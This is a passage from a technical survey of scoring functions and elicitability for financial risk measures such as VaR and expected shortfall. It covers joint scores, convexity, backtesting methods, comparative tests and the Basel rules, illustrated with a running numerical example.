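The count also depends on the definition. Fissler and Ziegel proposed counting the entries in the shortest elicitable vector that includes the measure itself. Under that definition, the squared mean needs two numbers, as variance and ES still do.

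All of this assumes that each score uses one outcome. If a score may use two independent outcomes from the same distribution, variance needs only one number. Half the squared difference of two independent draws has the variance as its mean, so the score

(x − (y₁ − y₂)²/2)²

elicits the variance alone. In the running example the draws differ by 10 with probability 0.108, by 50 with probability 0.072 and by 40 with probability 0.0048, and the average is 5.4 + 90 + 3.84 = 99.24. The coin argument does not apply, because two independent draws from a mixture can come from different parts of it. As Frongillo and Kash point out, such scores need much more information. The owner of a trading book, who sees one loss a day, can't use them without assuming that some days are alike.

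### Other tail measures

The same approach extends directly to spectral measures with finitely many levels. For the average of ES at levels 0.95 and 0.99, L is the average of the two Rockafellar–Uryasev losses, each with its own reserve. The forecaster reports both VaRs and the average ES, which in the running example are 10, 50 and 46. In general, a weighted average of ES at k levels below 1 needs k + 1 numbers, and Frongillo and Kash prove that fewer are not enough on rich classes of distributions. If the average puts any weight on the largest possible loss, Fissler and Ziegel believe that no finite number of reports is enough.

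Weighted averages of ES and the mean, the coherent Bayes risk measures from the previous section, can also be estimated jointly with VaR alone, because the mean adds a term to L that contains the outcome but no new reserve. Wang and Wei proved in 2020 that, under a continuity assumption, ES is the only coherent and comonotonic-additive risk measure that is jointly elicitable with VaR at the same level. Without such an assumption, the mean and its weighted averages with ES would also qualify.

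Fissler and colleagues instead start with any risk measure, which they call the generator, and apply it only to the worst 1 − α share of losses. In the running example, this tail is 50 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. Using the mean as the generator gives ES, which is 42. The median gives median shortfall, which is 50, and the 0.95-expectile gives 49.5.

Their main theorem says that the resulting tail measure is jointly elicitable with VaR if the generator has a strictly consistent score S*(x, y) that is strictly increasing in the outcome y. The joint score is

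S(v, x, y) = 1{y > v} S*(x, y) + (1{y ≤ v} − α) S*(x, v).

For a fixed x, this is a quantile score with S*(x, ·) as its increasing function, so setting v to VaR minimises the expected score. The expected score is then 1 − α times the expected value of S* over the tail, so the best x is the generator's value over the tail.

Most familiar scores are not increasing in y. Adding a function of y to S* can fix this without changing which x is best, but only if the slope of S* in y has a lower bound that does not depend on x. Squared error has slope 2(y − x), which has no such bound when forecasts can be arbitrarily large. Replacing x² with x²/(1 + |x|) in Savage's formula keeps the slope bounded, and the same function works for expectiles. This gives the first joint score for VaR and the tail expectile.

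The theorem does not extend to every tail-risk measure. CoVaR, a measure of systemic risk, is the VaR of one institution's loss given that another institution's loss is at or above its own VaR. Fissler and Hoga showed in 2023 that CoVaR and the other institution's VaR are generally not jointly elicitable, even though they have an identification function. The construction fails because each observation consists of two losses.

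Range Value at Risk averages the quantiles between two levels, so it excludes the most extreme losses. In the running example, its value between 0.95 and 0.98 is (0.01 × 10 + 0.02 × 50)/0.03, or 36.7. It is also a difference between multiples of two ES values, (0.05 × 42 − 0.02 × 50)/0.03. A difference of two minima is not in general a minimum, so Frongillo and Kash's theorem does not apply directly. Fissler and colleagues generalise an earlier result by Fissler and Ziegel to give a score for the triple of Range Value at Risk and the quantiles at both ends. This score applies S* only to outcomes between the two reported quantiles, and adds quantile scores steep enough that the true quantiles remain the best reports.

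If a tail measure is jointly elicitable with VaR, its generator is also elicitable, at least for losses with a lower bound. Variance is not elicitable on rich classes of distributions, so the variance of the tail, 256 in the running example, is not jointly elicitable with VaR on such classes. It can be elicited using three numbers, which are VaR, ES and the tail average of Y². A tail measure may never need more than one number beyond what its generator needs, as is the case for tail variance. Fissler and colleagues leave the general question open and expect it to be very hard to answer with current techniques.

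## When does the expected score have only one minimum?

Strict consistency makes the expected score lowest at the true value. It does not obviously rule out other local minima, where a numerical search could get stuck. For most measures that consist of one number, there are none. The expected joint score for VaR and ES also has a single minimum when the forecast is one fixed pair, but it can have more when the forecasts depend on market conditions.

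### Averages of single-valley scores

Some textbooks require a scoring function to be zero when the forecast equals the outcome and to rise as the forecast moves away from it in either direction. Han and colleagues call such scores classical and describe the negative of the score as unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak. The requirement applies to each outcome separately, so the expected score, which averages over outcomes, can still have several local minima.

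For any single outcome y, the score |x − y|/(1 + |x − y|) has only one minimum, but its expected value can have several local minima. If the outcomes 0 and 3 are equally likely, the expected score is 0.375 at x = 0 and at x = 3, but 0.6 halfway between them. In the running example, the expected score has local minima at 0, 10 and 50, with values of 0.09, 0.86 and 0.94. A search that starts at 60 and always moves downhill will stop at 50, the worst of the three.

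If a score is convex in the forecast for every outcome, the expected score is convex too. Convexity means that the score at any weighted average of two forecasts is at most the same weighted average of their scores. A convex curve cannot have two separate valleys, because between them it would have to rise above the straight line joining their lowest points.

A score's expected value can fall to a single minimum and then rise even if the score is not convex. For a forecast x and a positive loss y, log x + y/x is one of Savage's scores for the mean, up to a term that does not depend on x. If the mean is m, the expected score has slope (x − m)/x², which is negative below m and positive above it. The expected score is convex only up to x = 2m, after which it rises more and more slowly.

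| Score | One valley for each outcome | One valley for each distribution | Convex in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/(1 + d), where d is the absolute error | yes | no | no |
| log x + y/x, for positive losses | yes | yes | no |
| Pinball score | yes | yes | yes |

### Why one number usually means one valley

Fissler and Ziegel call a measure mixture-continuous if its value changes continuously as the weight in a mixture shifts from one distribution to another. Suppose that the class of distributions contains all mixtures of its members and that every possible forecast is the true value for some member. Then every strictly consistent score for a mixture-continuous measure is order-sensitive, so its expected value rises as the forecast moves away from the truth on either side. Fissler and Ziegel trace this result to Nau in 1985, Lambert in 2013, and Bellini and Bignozzi in 2015. Steinwart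 and colleagues reached the same conclusion through Osband's principle, under a stronger continuity condition.

The proof is a variation on the coin argument. Let t be the true value under F, let x be a wrong forecast, and let z lie between them. Choose a distribution G for which x is the true value. As the weight on F in a mixture of F and G rises from 0 to 1, the measure moves continuously from x to t, so some mixture has the value z. Under that mixture, z has a lower expected score than x, whereas under G, x has a lower expected score than z. The mixture's expected score is a weighted average of those under F and G, so z must also have a lower expected score than x under F.

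For example, let F be the running example, which has a mean of 2.6, and compare 10 and 5 as forecasts of the mean. Let G be a certain loss of 10. The mixture with weight 0.676 on F and the rest on G has a mean of 5. Any strictly consistent score for the mean must therefore give 5 a lower expected score than 10 under F.

The theorem does not apply to the score d/(1 + d) because its best forecast can jump as the probabilities change. If the only possible outcomes are 0 and 3, the best forecast is the more likely of the two. When they are equally likely, both forecasts are best, so the score is not strictly consistent for any single-valued measure on a class that includes this distribution.

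The mode also jumps. If we swap the two small probabilities in the running example, so that 10 has probability 0.04 and 50 has 0.06, the mode is still 0. But under the score that counts misses, the expected score is 0.96 for a forecast of 10 and 0.94 for a forecast of 50, although 10 is closer to the mode.

VaR can jump too when distributions have gaps. If a loss is 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the 95% VaR jumps from 0 to 100 as p rises past 0.05. The expected quantile score still has only one valley, because its slope, g′(x)(F(x) − α), can only change sign from negative to positive.

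An expected score with only one minimum can still have zero slope elsewhere. Savage's formula with φ(x) = x⁴ gives a strictly consistent score for the mean, and in the running example its expected value has slope 12x²(x − 2.6). This slope is zero at the mean and also at x = 0, which is not a minimum because the expected score keeps falling as x increases past 0. A gradient method that starts at x = 0 will therefore stay there.

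Fissler and Ziegel also prove that if the expected score is continuous in the forecast, any forecast whose expected score is close enough to the minimum is close to the true value. They call this self-calibration. In the running example, any forecast whose expected pinball score is within 0.01 of the minimum lies within 1 of VaR. Because of self-calibration, if the average score over the data converges to the expected score uniformly over all forecasts, the forecast that minimises the average score converges to the true value.

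### What "closer to the truth" means for a pair

The argument about mixtures extends to several numbers, except that the vector of true values may follow a curved path as the mixture shifts from G to F. The expected score falls along that path. Fissler and Ziegel conclude that, under the same conditions as before, the expected score has no local minimum other than the true vector.

For mean and variance, the path is an arch. Suppose the forecast is (12.6, 99.24) and the truth is (2.6, 99.24). An equal mixture of the running example and the same loss increased by 10 has mean 7.6 and variance 124.24, which is the top of the arch. Under the running example, the expected value of the score log s + (y − m)²/s − 1 falls from 5.61 at the forecast to 4.82 at the top of the arch and 4.60 at the true pair.

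With one number, a forecast is closer to the truth if it lies between the truth and another forecast. With two or more, Fissler and Ziegel distinguish three ways to define order-sensitivity:

- **Metrical.** A smaller distance from the truth never gives a worse expected score.
- **Componentwise.** Moving some components towards their true values, without worsening any other, never gives a worse expected score.
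- **On line segments.** The expected score never falls as the forecast moves away from the truth along a straight line.

Metrical order-sensitivity implies componentwise order-sensitivity, which implies order-sensitivity on line segments. The metrical version is hard to satisfy even when the forecast is a single number. Squared error is essentially the only score for the mean that satisfies it, and no score for VaR satisfies it on rich classes of distributions. In the running example, VaR forecasts of 5 and 15 are equally far from the true value, but the first raises the expected pinball score by 0.25 and the second by only 0.05.

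Strict componentwise order-sensitivity is impossible for (mean, variance) and (VaR, ES). If a score for (VaR, ES) had it, the best ES report would be the true ES whatever VaR was reported, so the score would elicit ES alone, which no score can do. Under the joint score, the best ES report depends on the VaR report. For example, with VaR reported as 50, correcting the ES report from 50 to 42 raises the expected score from 3.91 to 3.93.

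Order-sensitivity on line segments is possible for both pairs, but not every strictly consistent score has it. For mean and variance, Fissler and Ziegel give a condition that the joint scores with h(s) = 1/sᵏ and k > 0 satisfy for k up to 2. At k = 1 the score is the normal log-likelihood from the previous section, with its sign reversed. At k = 3 the score is still strictly consistent, but in the running example its expected value falls from 0.000346 to 0.000316 as the forecast moves from (152.6, 399.24) to (202.6, 499.24), directly away from the true pair along a straight line. The true pair is still the only local minimum, so there is a downhill path to it, but that path isn't straight.

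For VaR and ES, the corresponding scores with h(e) = 1/eᵇ are order-sensitive on line segments when 0 < b ≤ 1 and the loss has a smooth distribution function, a finite mean and a unique α-quantile. These scores include the 1/e version, where b = 1.

### The shape of the joint score

The 1/e version of the joint score has the expected value

log e + G(v)/e − 1.

For a fixed v, its slope in e is (e − G(v))/e², so the curve falls until e reaches G(v) and then rises. It is convex only for e below 2G(v), which is 84 in the running example when v = 10. This matters for numerical methods that rely on curvature. Newton's method, which jumps to the lowest point of a parabola fitted to the curve, fails above 84 because the parabola opens downwards. From an ES forecast of 100, it jumps to 462.5.

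So the joint score isn't convex, but it has the next best property. Consider all pairs (v, e), with e positive, whose expected score is at most some level t. Multiplying the inequality by e turns it into

G(v) + e log e − (t + 1)e ≤ 0.

G is convex in v, e log e is convex in e, and the last term is linear, so the left side is convex in v and e together. The pairs (v, e) at which it is at most zero therefore form a convex set. Every sublevel set of the expected score is thus convex, which means the score is quasi-convex, so along any straight line it never rises and then falls.

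Patton and colleagues plotted the contours of this expected score for a standard normal loss and found them convex. They cite a 2017 result by Fissler that establishes this convexity for distributions with a finite mean, a continuous density, a unique α-quantile and a positive ES. The rewritten inequality shows that a finite mean is enough, so the result also covers distributions with jumps, such as the empirical distribution of a sample of losses. When a single pair (v, e) is fitted to any data set, every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, although a whole interval of v values can attain it.

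Multiplying by the denominator also works for entropic value at risk. In the form used by Han and colleagues, the expected scoring function is convex in the auxiliary variable, but the risk measure minimises a transformed version of it, which need not be convex. In the running example, the transformed objective falls to 48.6 and then climbs towards 50 without ever reaching it, which a convex curve cannot do. Multiplying by t shows that (1/t) log(E[exp(tY)]/(1 − α)) is at most m when

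log E[exp(tY)] − log(1 − α) − mt ≤ 0.

The left side is convex in t, so the objective has one valley.

### Forecasts that depend on market conditions

In a regression, v and e are functions of covariates, such as recent volatility, whose parameters we estimate. The rewriting above no longer works, because each day's score has a different e in the denominator. The total score is a sum of functions of the parameters that may have their minima at different values.

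If the model is linear and correct, order-sensitivity on line segments still rules out false local minima in the expected score. Moving the parameters away from their true values in a straight line also moves each day's forecast pair away from that day's true pair in a straight line. No day's expected score can then fall, so their sum can't fall either.

If the model is wrong, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a covariate x is 1 on half of all days and −1 on the other half, and a model sets ES to 50 + θx. The true ES is 10 every day, and the VaR forecasts are correct. The average expected score is 3.11 at θ = 0 and falls to two equal minima of 2.95 at θ = 38.7 and θ = −38.7. At each minimum, the ES forecast is 11.3 on half of the days, which is nearly right, and 88.7 on the rest. Even a correct model can have extra minima in a finite sample, because averages over the observed losses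 differ from the model's expected values. More minima can arise if an agent's choices change the loss distribution.

A score that is convex in the forecast avoids the problem for linear models, whatever the data and whether or not the model is correct. Finocchiaro and Frongillo (2018) found in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties* that essentially every continuous elicitable one-number measure has such a score when the loss has finitely many possible values. The main further requirement is that the identification function be reasonably smooth.

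The proof uses the freedom that Osband's principle leaves. A smooth score has slope k(x)V(x, y), and it is convex if this slope never falls as x rises, for any outcome y. The task is to find one positive weight k that works for all outcomes. With two outcomes, let f(x) and g(x) be the values of V for the lower and the higher outcome. Between the two outcomes, f is positive and g is negative. If x is the true value when the higher outcome has probability p, then (1 − p)f(x) + p g(x) = 0, so f(x)/(−g(x)) = p/(1 − p). This ratio rises with x, because a higher forecast is correct only for a higher p. With the weight k = 1/√(−fg), the two slopes are

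√(p/(1 − p)) and −√((1 − p)/p),

and both rise with x. With more outcomes, each pair of outcomes limits how fast k may grow or shrink, and Finocchiaro and Frongillo show that these limits are always compatible. One of their examples has three outcomes and a measure between 0 and 1. The obvious identification function for one outcome is 1/2 + x − x², which starts to fall at x = 1/2. Multiplying it by exp(2x² − x) makes it rise throughout, and the same weight works for the other two outcomes.

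They leave open whether the result extends to infinitely many outcomes, such as losses on a continuous scale, or to measures that consist of several numbers.

### Fitting the pair in practice

Dimitriadis and Bayer (2017), in *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework*, fitted linear models for VaR and ES with the joint scores. Citing Fissler, they report that none of the applicable scores is convex, so they put much of their effort into searching for the minimum. They take starting values from two ordinary quantile regressions, one at the VaR level and one at the level where the quantile would equal ES if losses were normal (about 0.98 for a 95% ES).

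From there they run the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which searches by comparing values of the function and needs no derivatives. They then add random noise to the result, rerun the algorithm from the new point, and keep whichever estimate has the lower score. The search stops when ten attempts in a row fail to lower the score. In their experiments, the estimates were very close to those from simulated annealing, a slower global search method.

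They also tried to solve for the parameters at which the slopes of the score average zero, by minimising the squared size of those averages. This was unstable and often diverged, because for a fixed v the slope (e − G(v))/e² is zero at the right answer but also approaches zero as e grows without limit. In the running example with v = 10, the slope increases from zero at the right answer until e = 84 and then falls, so a search for a small slope that starts above 84 moves towards infinity.

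He, Tan and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors*, are more sceptical of joint minimisation. They point out that Nelder–Mead can stop at points that are not even stationary, and that the number of evaluations needed for a guaranteed global search grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For a twice-differentiable function of ten parameters, the worst-case bound they cite is about ten billion evaluations for an accuracy of 0.01, ignoring constants. The joint score doesn't meet that smoothness condition, because it isn't differentiable everywhere.

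He and colleagues prefer the two-step regression described earlier, which Barendse proposed in 2020 with least squares as the second step. Both steps are convex, and the second has an explicit solution. But the least-squares step is sensitive to extreme losses, because at α = 0.95 it multiplies every excess over VaR by 20. They therefore replace squared error in that step with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. As the sample grows, they raise the error size at which the loss becomes linear. In simulations with light and heavy tails, they found this version faster and more stable than the joint estimator of Dimitriadis and Bayer, and less sensitive to heavy tails.

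Another way to obtain convexity is to change which numbers the model describes. Frongillo and Kash use the fact that any list of expected values has a strongly convex score, essentially a sum of squared errors. The earlier route to the variance, through the means of Y and Y², is therefore convex. A similar change works for VaR and ES. Let w = 1/e and c = v/e. The joint score becomes

−log w + c + (wy − c)⁺/(1 − α) − 1,

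which is convex in c and w together, because −log w is convex and the positive part of a linear function is convex. If a model makes 1/ES and the ratio of VaR to ES linear in its parameters, the average score is convex for any data set, though the coefficients are harder to interpret.

A wrong model can still forecast badly even when the expected score is convex. In the example with two kinds of day, setting 1/ES to 0.02 + θx gives a single minimum at θ = 0, where the model forecasts an ES of 50 every day instead of 10.

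## How are risk forecasts compared and checked against outcomes?

A bank supervisor can use a calibration test, or traditional backtest, to check whether a bank's reported risk numbers agree with its losses. This test requires an identification function. Checking whether the bank forecasts better than a standard model takes a comparative backtest, which requires a strictly consistent score. The two tests can disagree, because a forecaster who passes the calibration test may still forecast worse than one who fails it.

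### Calibration tests

For continuous losses, the loss exceeds a correct VaR forecast with probability 1 − α. If every day's forecast is correct, the number of exceedances in n days has a binomial distribution, even if the loss distribution changes daily. Davis shows that the observed frequency of exceedances converges to 1 − α under almost no conditions on the data. The corresponding results for means, and so for ES, need stronger assumptions.

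A forecaster can pass tests of frequency and independence without knowing anything about the losses, though. Suppose someone draws a random number every morning and reports an absurdly high 95% VaR with probability 0.95 and an absurdly low one otherwise. Losses exceed these forecasts on 5 per cent of days, independently from one day to the next.

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, therefore require conditional calibration, which means that the identification function must have an expected value of zero given everything known the day before. The test multiplies the function's daily values by quantities known in advance, called test functions, and checks whether the products average zero. The random reporter fails when the forecast itself is used as a test function, because all the exceedances occur on days with a low forecast. Test functions must be chosen carefully.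 When Nolde and Ziegel added the previous days' values of the identification function as test functions, their test for 99% VaR rejected every model in a simulation, including the true one.

The identification function for a reported VaR of v and ES of e has two components. One counts exceedances, and the other is L(v, y) − e, where L is the Rockafellar–Uryasev loss. In the running example, the second component averages zero for the correct VaR of 10 and ES of 42, but also for a VaR of 0 and an ES of 52. The exceedance component detects this error because losses exceed 0 on 10 per cent of days. A wrong v can only raise the average of L, so it cannot hide an understated ES, but it can make a correct ES look understated. With v = 0, a reported ES of 42 looks 10 too low.

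### Testing a difference in scores

Calibration statistics are a poor way to rank forecasters. In one of Nolde and Ziegel's simulations, a "magician" knows the process that generates the losses, while a "historian" uses the sample quantile of the last 1,000 days. Over 5,000 days, losses exceeded the magician's 99% VaR forecasts 1.08 per cent of the time and the historian's 0.96 per cent. The historian looks better because 0.96 is closer to the expected 1 per cent. The average pinball score, for which lower is better, correctly ranks the magician first, with 0.0275 against the historian's 0.0302.

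Forecasters commonly use Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test to check whether such a gap could be luck. For example, suppose a truthful forecaster reports a VaR of 10 and an ES of 42, while a rival reports the same VaR but an ES of only 21. Both are scored with the joint score log e + L(v, y)/e − 1.

1. For each day, subtract the rival's score from the truthful forecaster's. The difference is 0.46 when the loss is 0 or 10, and −18.59 when it is 50.
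2. Average the differences. Their expected value is −0.31, in favour of the truthful forecaster.
3. Divide the average by its standard error. The daily differences have a standard deviation of 3.73, so over 250 independent days the standard error is 0.24. With real data it has to allow for dependence between days.
4. Compare the ratio with a normal distribution. Here it is typically around −1.3, short of the −1.645 that a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires.

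A forecaster who reports half the true expected shortfall scores better than a truthful forecaster on 96 per cent of days. Even with an error that large, the truthful forecaster is significantly better in only 30 per cent of 250-day samples.

Nolde and Ziegel use this test in a three-zone regulatory scheme that Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting proposed in 2016. A bank's model is in the green zone if it is significantly better than the regulator's standard model, in the red zone if it is significantly worse, and in the yellow zone otherwise. If the bank uses the truthful forecaster's forecasts and the standard model produces the rival's, a test on 250 days of data places the bank's model in the green zone 30 per cent of the time, in the yellow zone 69 per cent and in the red zone 1 per cent.

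This scheme puts the burden of proof on the bank. In a traditional backtest, a bank passes unless there is enough evidence that its model is wrong, so a short or uninformative sample helps the bank. In the comparative version, a model worse than the standard has at most about a 5 per cent chance of reaching the green zone, as long as the normal approximation holds. The drawback is that a model exactly as good as the standard lands in the yellow zone about 90 per cent of the time.

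Nolde and Ziegel ran both types of test on 10,920 daily forecasts for the NASDAQ Composite index, with data from 1971 to 2016. All six methods fit a GARCH volatility model to the last 500 days, with either normal shocks or skewed, heavy-tailed ones. They then estimate the tail of the shocks from the assumed distribution, from past shocks directly, or with extreme value theory, which fits a special tail distribution to the largest past shocks. These are the results for VaR and ES at 97.5 per cent:

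| Assumed shocks | Source of the tail estimate | p-value, simple calibration test | p-value, conditional test | Rank with h(e) = 1/√e | Rank with h(e) = 1/e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | assumed distribution | 0.000 | 0.000 | 6 | 6 |
| Normal | past shocks | 0.022 | 0.035 | 4 | 4 |
| Normal | extreme value theory | 0.261 | 0.015 | 1 | 2 |
| Skewed | assumed distribution | 0.001 | 0.248 | 5 | 5 |
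| Skewed | past shocks | 0.139 | 0.067 | 3 | 3 |
| Skewed | extreme value theory | 0.327 | 0.117 | 2 | 1 |

The conditional test rejects all three methods with normal shocks at the 5 per cent level, yet one of them ranks first or second. Nolde and Ziegel find this puzzling and suggest that their test functions are sensitive mainly to how well the volatility model fits, while the scores depend more on how a method estimates the tail.

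Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, found a sharper conflict between calibration tests and average scores in 99% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 E-mini futures between 2008 and 2022. They compared a model that uses intraday prices, a GARCH model, and historical simulation, which takes the sample quantile of the last 250 days. The calibration test rejected the first two, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.006, but not historical simulation (0.321). Yet historical simulation had the worst average score, 5.11 against 4.02 and 4.09 for the other two.

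The average score can be split into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if the forecasts were corrected with a linear regression. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the best constant forecast, and uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast. Historical simulation has lower miscalibration than the intraday model (0.08 against 0.27), but also lower discrimination (0.54 against 1.83). Its forecasts are at about the right level on average but barely react when risk changes. A regulator who relies on calibration alone would accept historical simulation and reject the intraday model, even though the intraday model gives the most useful warnings.

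### When two valid scores disagree

The two scores in the NASDAQ table rank different forecasts first, although both are strictly consistent. Strict consistency requires only that the correct forecast have the best expected score, and it leaves open how heavily a score penalises each error.

Suppose one forecaster in the running example reports a VaR of 5 and another reports 40, when the true value is 10. The expected quantile score has slope g′(x)(F(x) − α), so the first error raises it by 0.05(g(10) − g(5)) and the second by 0.01(g(40) − g(10)). For the pinball score, g(x) = x, these increases are 0.25 and 0.30, so the forecast of 5 scores better. With g(x) = log x, they are 0.035 and 0.014, so the forecast of 40 scores better.

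Such reversals cannot happen if both forecasts err on the same side and one is always closer to the truth. Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014 that they also cannot happen if both forecasters make the best use of what they know and one knows everything the other does. The better-informed forecaster then has the lower expected score under every consistent score. Real models usually differ in their mistakes as well as their information, so the choice of score can affect how they rank.

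For VaR and ES, Nolde and Ziegel recommend the joint score with h(e) = 1/e. It is unaffected by a change of units and puts weaker requirements on the tail than similar scores that give large losses more weight. It also agreed better with the calibration tests in the NASDAQ data, although that is only one series. For VaR alone, g(x) = log x has the same advantages. It also penalises overstatement less than the pinball score does, which may suit a supervisor better than a bank.

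### Can expected shortfall be backtested?

After Gneiting proved that ES is not elicitable, some people in finance concluded that nobody could backtest it, which would have been a serious objection to using it in regulation. Several replies with differing arguments appeared between 2013 and 2016.

Acerbi and Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for testing one. The usual VaR backtest, for example, counts exceedances without computing a score. They proposed tests for ES based on the size of the losses beyond VaR. Their argument is right about calibration, since L(v, y) − e has a mean of zero when both forecasts are correct. But the test requires a VaR forecast as well as an ES forecast, and it does not solve the problem of ranking forecasters.

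Emmer, Kratz and Tasche suggested approximating ES by an average of a few VaRs, each of which has an ordinary backtest. For ES at 0.95, they take the VaRs at 0.95, 0.9625, 0.975 and 0.9875. In the running example these are 10, 50, 50 and 50, which average 40, close to the ES of 42. But the approximation ignores everything beyond the highest level. If 0.01 of the 0.04 probability at 50 moves to 5,000, the average stays at 40 while ES rises to 1,032, so a bank could pass all four backtests with a badly wrong ES.

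Davis starts from Karl Popper's view that a statement is meaningful only if some evidence could show it to be false. The claim that tomorrow's loss has distribution F fails this test in practice, because each day's distribution produces only one loss. Davis therefore proposes judging the whole sequence of forecasts using only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the model behind them. This principle comes from Philip Dawid's work on probability forecasting. One of Dawid's examples is a weather forecaster in Chicago who made 2,820 forecasts between 1972 and 1976. On days with the same stated chance of rain, it rained about as often as forecast, although nobody could say whether any single forecast was right.

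Davis leaves open whether a measure must be elicitable to be backtested. He sees the main weakness of ES instead as the dependence of its estimates on a part of the tail that the data cannot determine. Adding a loss of 50,000 with probability 1 in 50,000 to the running example raises ES from 42 to 62 and leaves VaR at 10. A sample of 250 days has only a 0.5 per cent chance of containing that loss. No choice of score can solve this, because the information is missing from the data.

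Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting replied in 2016 that the joint score makes comparative backtests possible for VaR and ES together. This answers the objection about ranking, but only for the pair. For example, in the earlier table of joint scores, the true ES with a VaR of 0 scores 3.98, worse than the 3.93 for the true VaR with double the true ES. Nolde and Ziegel acknowledge that when a pair fails a backtest, it is unclear whether VaR, ES or both caused the failure.

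ES forecasts can therefore be backtested, in the sense of being checked against outcomes, but any average score used to rank them must also take VaR into account.

### The Basel rules

The Basel Committee's 2019 standard for market risk uses ES at 97.5% to set capital for banks that use their own models. For a normal distribution, this is almost equal to the 99% VaR it replaces (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33). The backtests still count VaR exceedances, which are days when the loss is larger than the VaR. For the bank as a whole, up to four exceedances of the 99% VaR in about 250 trading days put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Capital requirements are higher outside the green zone. A single trading desk must use the regulator's standardised formula if it has more than 12 exceedances at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%.

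These zones use the same colours as those in the comparative scheme, but they grade the evidence against one model without comparing it to a rival. A bank with a correct 99% VaR has an 11 per cent chance of five or more exceedances. A bank whose reported 99% VaR is really a 98% VaR still has a 44 per cent chance of landing in the green zone. The test only counts exceedances, so it does not check the size of the losses beyond VaR, which determines the ES used to set capital.

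Canada and Japan had the standard in force by 2024, but in 2025 the European Union postponed its version to January 2027.

Nolde and Ziegel would keep a calibration test as a first stage. Banks that pass would then go through a comparative backtest, which compares their forecasts with those of a flexible standard model, such as a GARCH model that has skewed shocks and estimates the tail from past shocks.

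### How much data a comparison needs

In the example with the truthful forecaster, the score difference is 0.46 on every day without a loss of 50, and this value can be calculated in advance from the two forecasts. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that, for quantiles and for VaR and ES together, the outcome affects the score difference only on days when the loss exceeds at least one of the VaR forecasts. The number of such days therefore acts as the sample size.

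Coelho also proves a lower bound that applies to every possible test. Take two VaR forecasts that differ by H, and two loss distributions. Under one distribution, the forecasts have the same expected pinball score. Under the other, one of them is better by Δ, which is at most (1 − α)H. For some such cases, a test with an error probability of at most δ under each distribution needs at least

α(1 − α)(H/Δ)² log(1/(4δ))

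days. The proof uses a loss that either equals the higher forecast or lies below both, so the only information in the data is how often the loss exceeds the lower forecast. For example, let H = 10 and δ = 0.05, and let Δ be half its largest possible value. The test then has to distinguish an exceedance rate of 1 − α from one that is half as large again. This takes at least 122 days at α = 0.95 and 637 days at α = 0.99. The expected number of exceedances is about six in both cases.

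Practical methods need more than this minimum. In simulations with normal outcomes, Coelho compared exact prediction intervals with ones that were too narrow or too wide. At coverage levels from 80 to 99.5 per cent, his own procedure typically needed 126 to 237 outcomes outside an interval to tell them apart. A regulatory window of 250 days contains about six exceedances of a correct 97.5% VaR.

When exceedances are few, the Diebold–Mariano test can mislead. On ordinary days, the forecaster who reports less risk scores better. If a sample contains hardly any large losses, this small advantage looks consistent and highly significant. Coelho simulated pairs of 99 per cent intervals with equal expected scores over 250 rounds. The test should have significantly favoured the narrower interval in 2.5 per cent of samples, but did so in 12 per cent with normal outcomes and 18.6 per cent with heavy-tailed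 ones. Two standard small-sample corrections barely helped. Taking critical values from resampled data kept this rate at or below 3.6 per cent in all but one case.

The same bias appears in real forecasts. Coelho compared six VaR and ES models on seven stock indices, using prices from January 2000 to September 2026. In 250-day windows at the 97.5 per cent level, 73 per cent of the significant results favoured the model with the lower ES. Of these, 18.4 per cent contradicted the ranking from all the days outside the window, compared with 6.9 per cent of the results that favoured the model with the higher ES. The gap between these two rates is uncertain because the windows overlap and share the same crises. Its 95 per cent interval is 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points.

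Without an assumption about the tail, a test of ES forecasts can show that the forecaster with the lower ES is worse, but it cannot show that this forecaster is better. In the running example, an ES report of 42 beats one of 84 when both come with the correct VaR. Adding the 1-in-50,000 chance of a 50,000 loss reverses the ranking, but a sample of ordinary length would almost certainly not include that loss. This makes Davis's concern about the unseen tail precise. A comparative backtest meant to reward a bank for a lower ES therefore has to assume some limit on how large losses can be.

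### Tests that can stop at any time

The tests described so far fix the number of days in advance. A supervisor who recalculates one every day and acts on the first significant result will reject correct forecasts far too often. Casgrain, Larsson and Ziegel (2023) avoid this in *Sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* by treating a test as a series of bets against the forecaster.

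The supervisor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets part of it each day. The payoffs are set so that the capital cannot grow on average if the forecasts are correct. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever exceeds 20 is at most 5 per cent. The supervisor can therefore check the capital daily and reject the forecasts as soon as it passes 20.

For ES, Wang, Wang and Ziegel designed a bet that pays

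(y − v)⁺ / ((1 − α)(e − v))

per unit staked. The VaR forecast v sets the threshold beyond which losses count, and the gap between e and v says how large the excess should be on average. With the correct forecasts of 10 and 42 in the running example, the bet pays 25 when the loss is 50 and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

If the bank instead reports an ES of 26, the figure that the faulty shorthand for ES gives, the payoff on a loss of 50 doubles to 50 and the expected payoff is 2. A supervisor who stakes 1/49 of the capital each day loses about 2 per cent of it on ordinary days and doubles it on every loss of 50. This stake gives the fastest average growth, and at that rate the capital takes about 380 days to reach 20.

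The guarantee depends on the VaR forecast. If the bank reports the correct ES of 42 with a VaR of 0, the expected payoff is 52/42, or 1.24, so the capital grows even though the ES is correct. Estimating the VaR causes the same problem, because any error in it can only raise the expected payoff.

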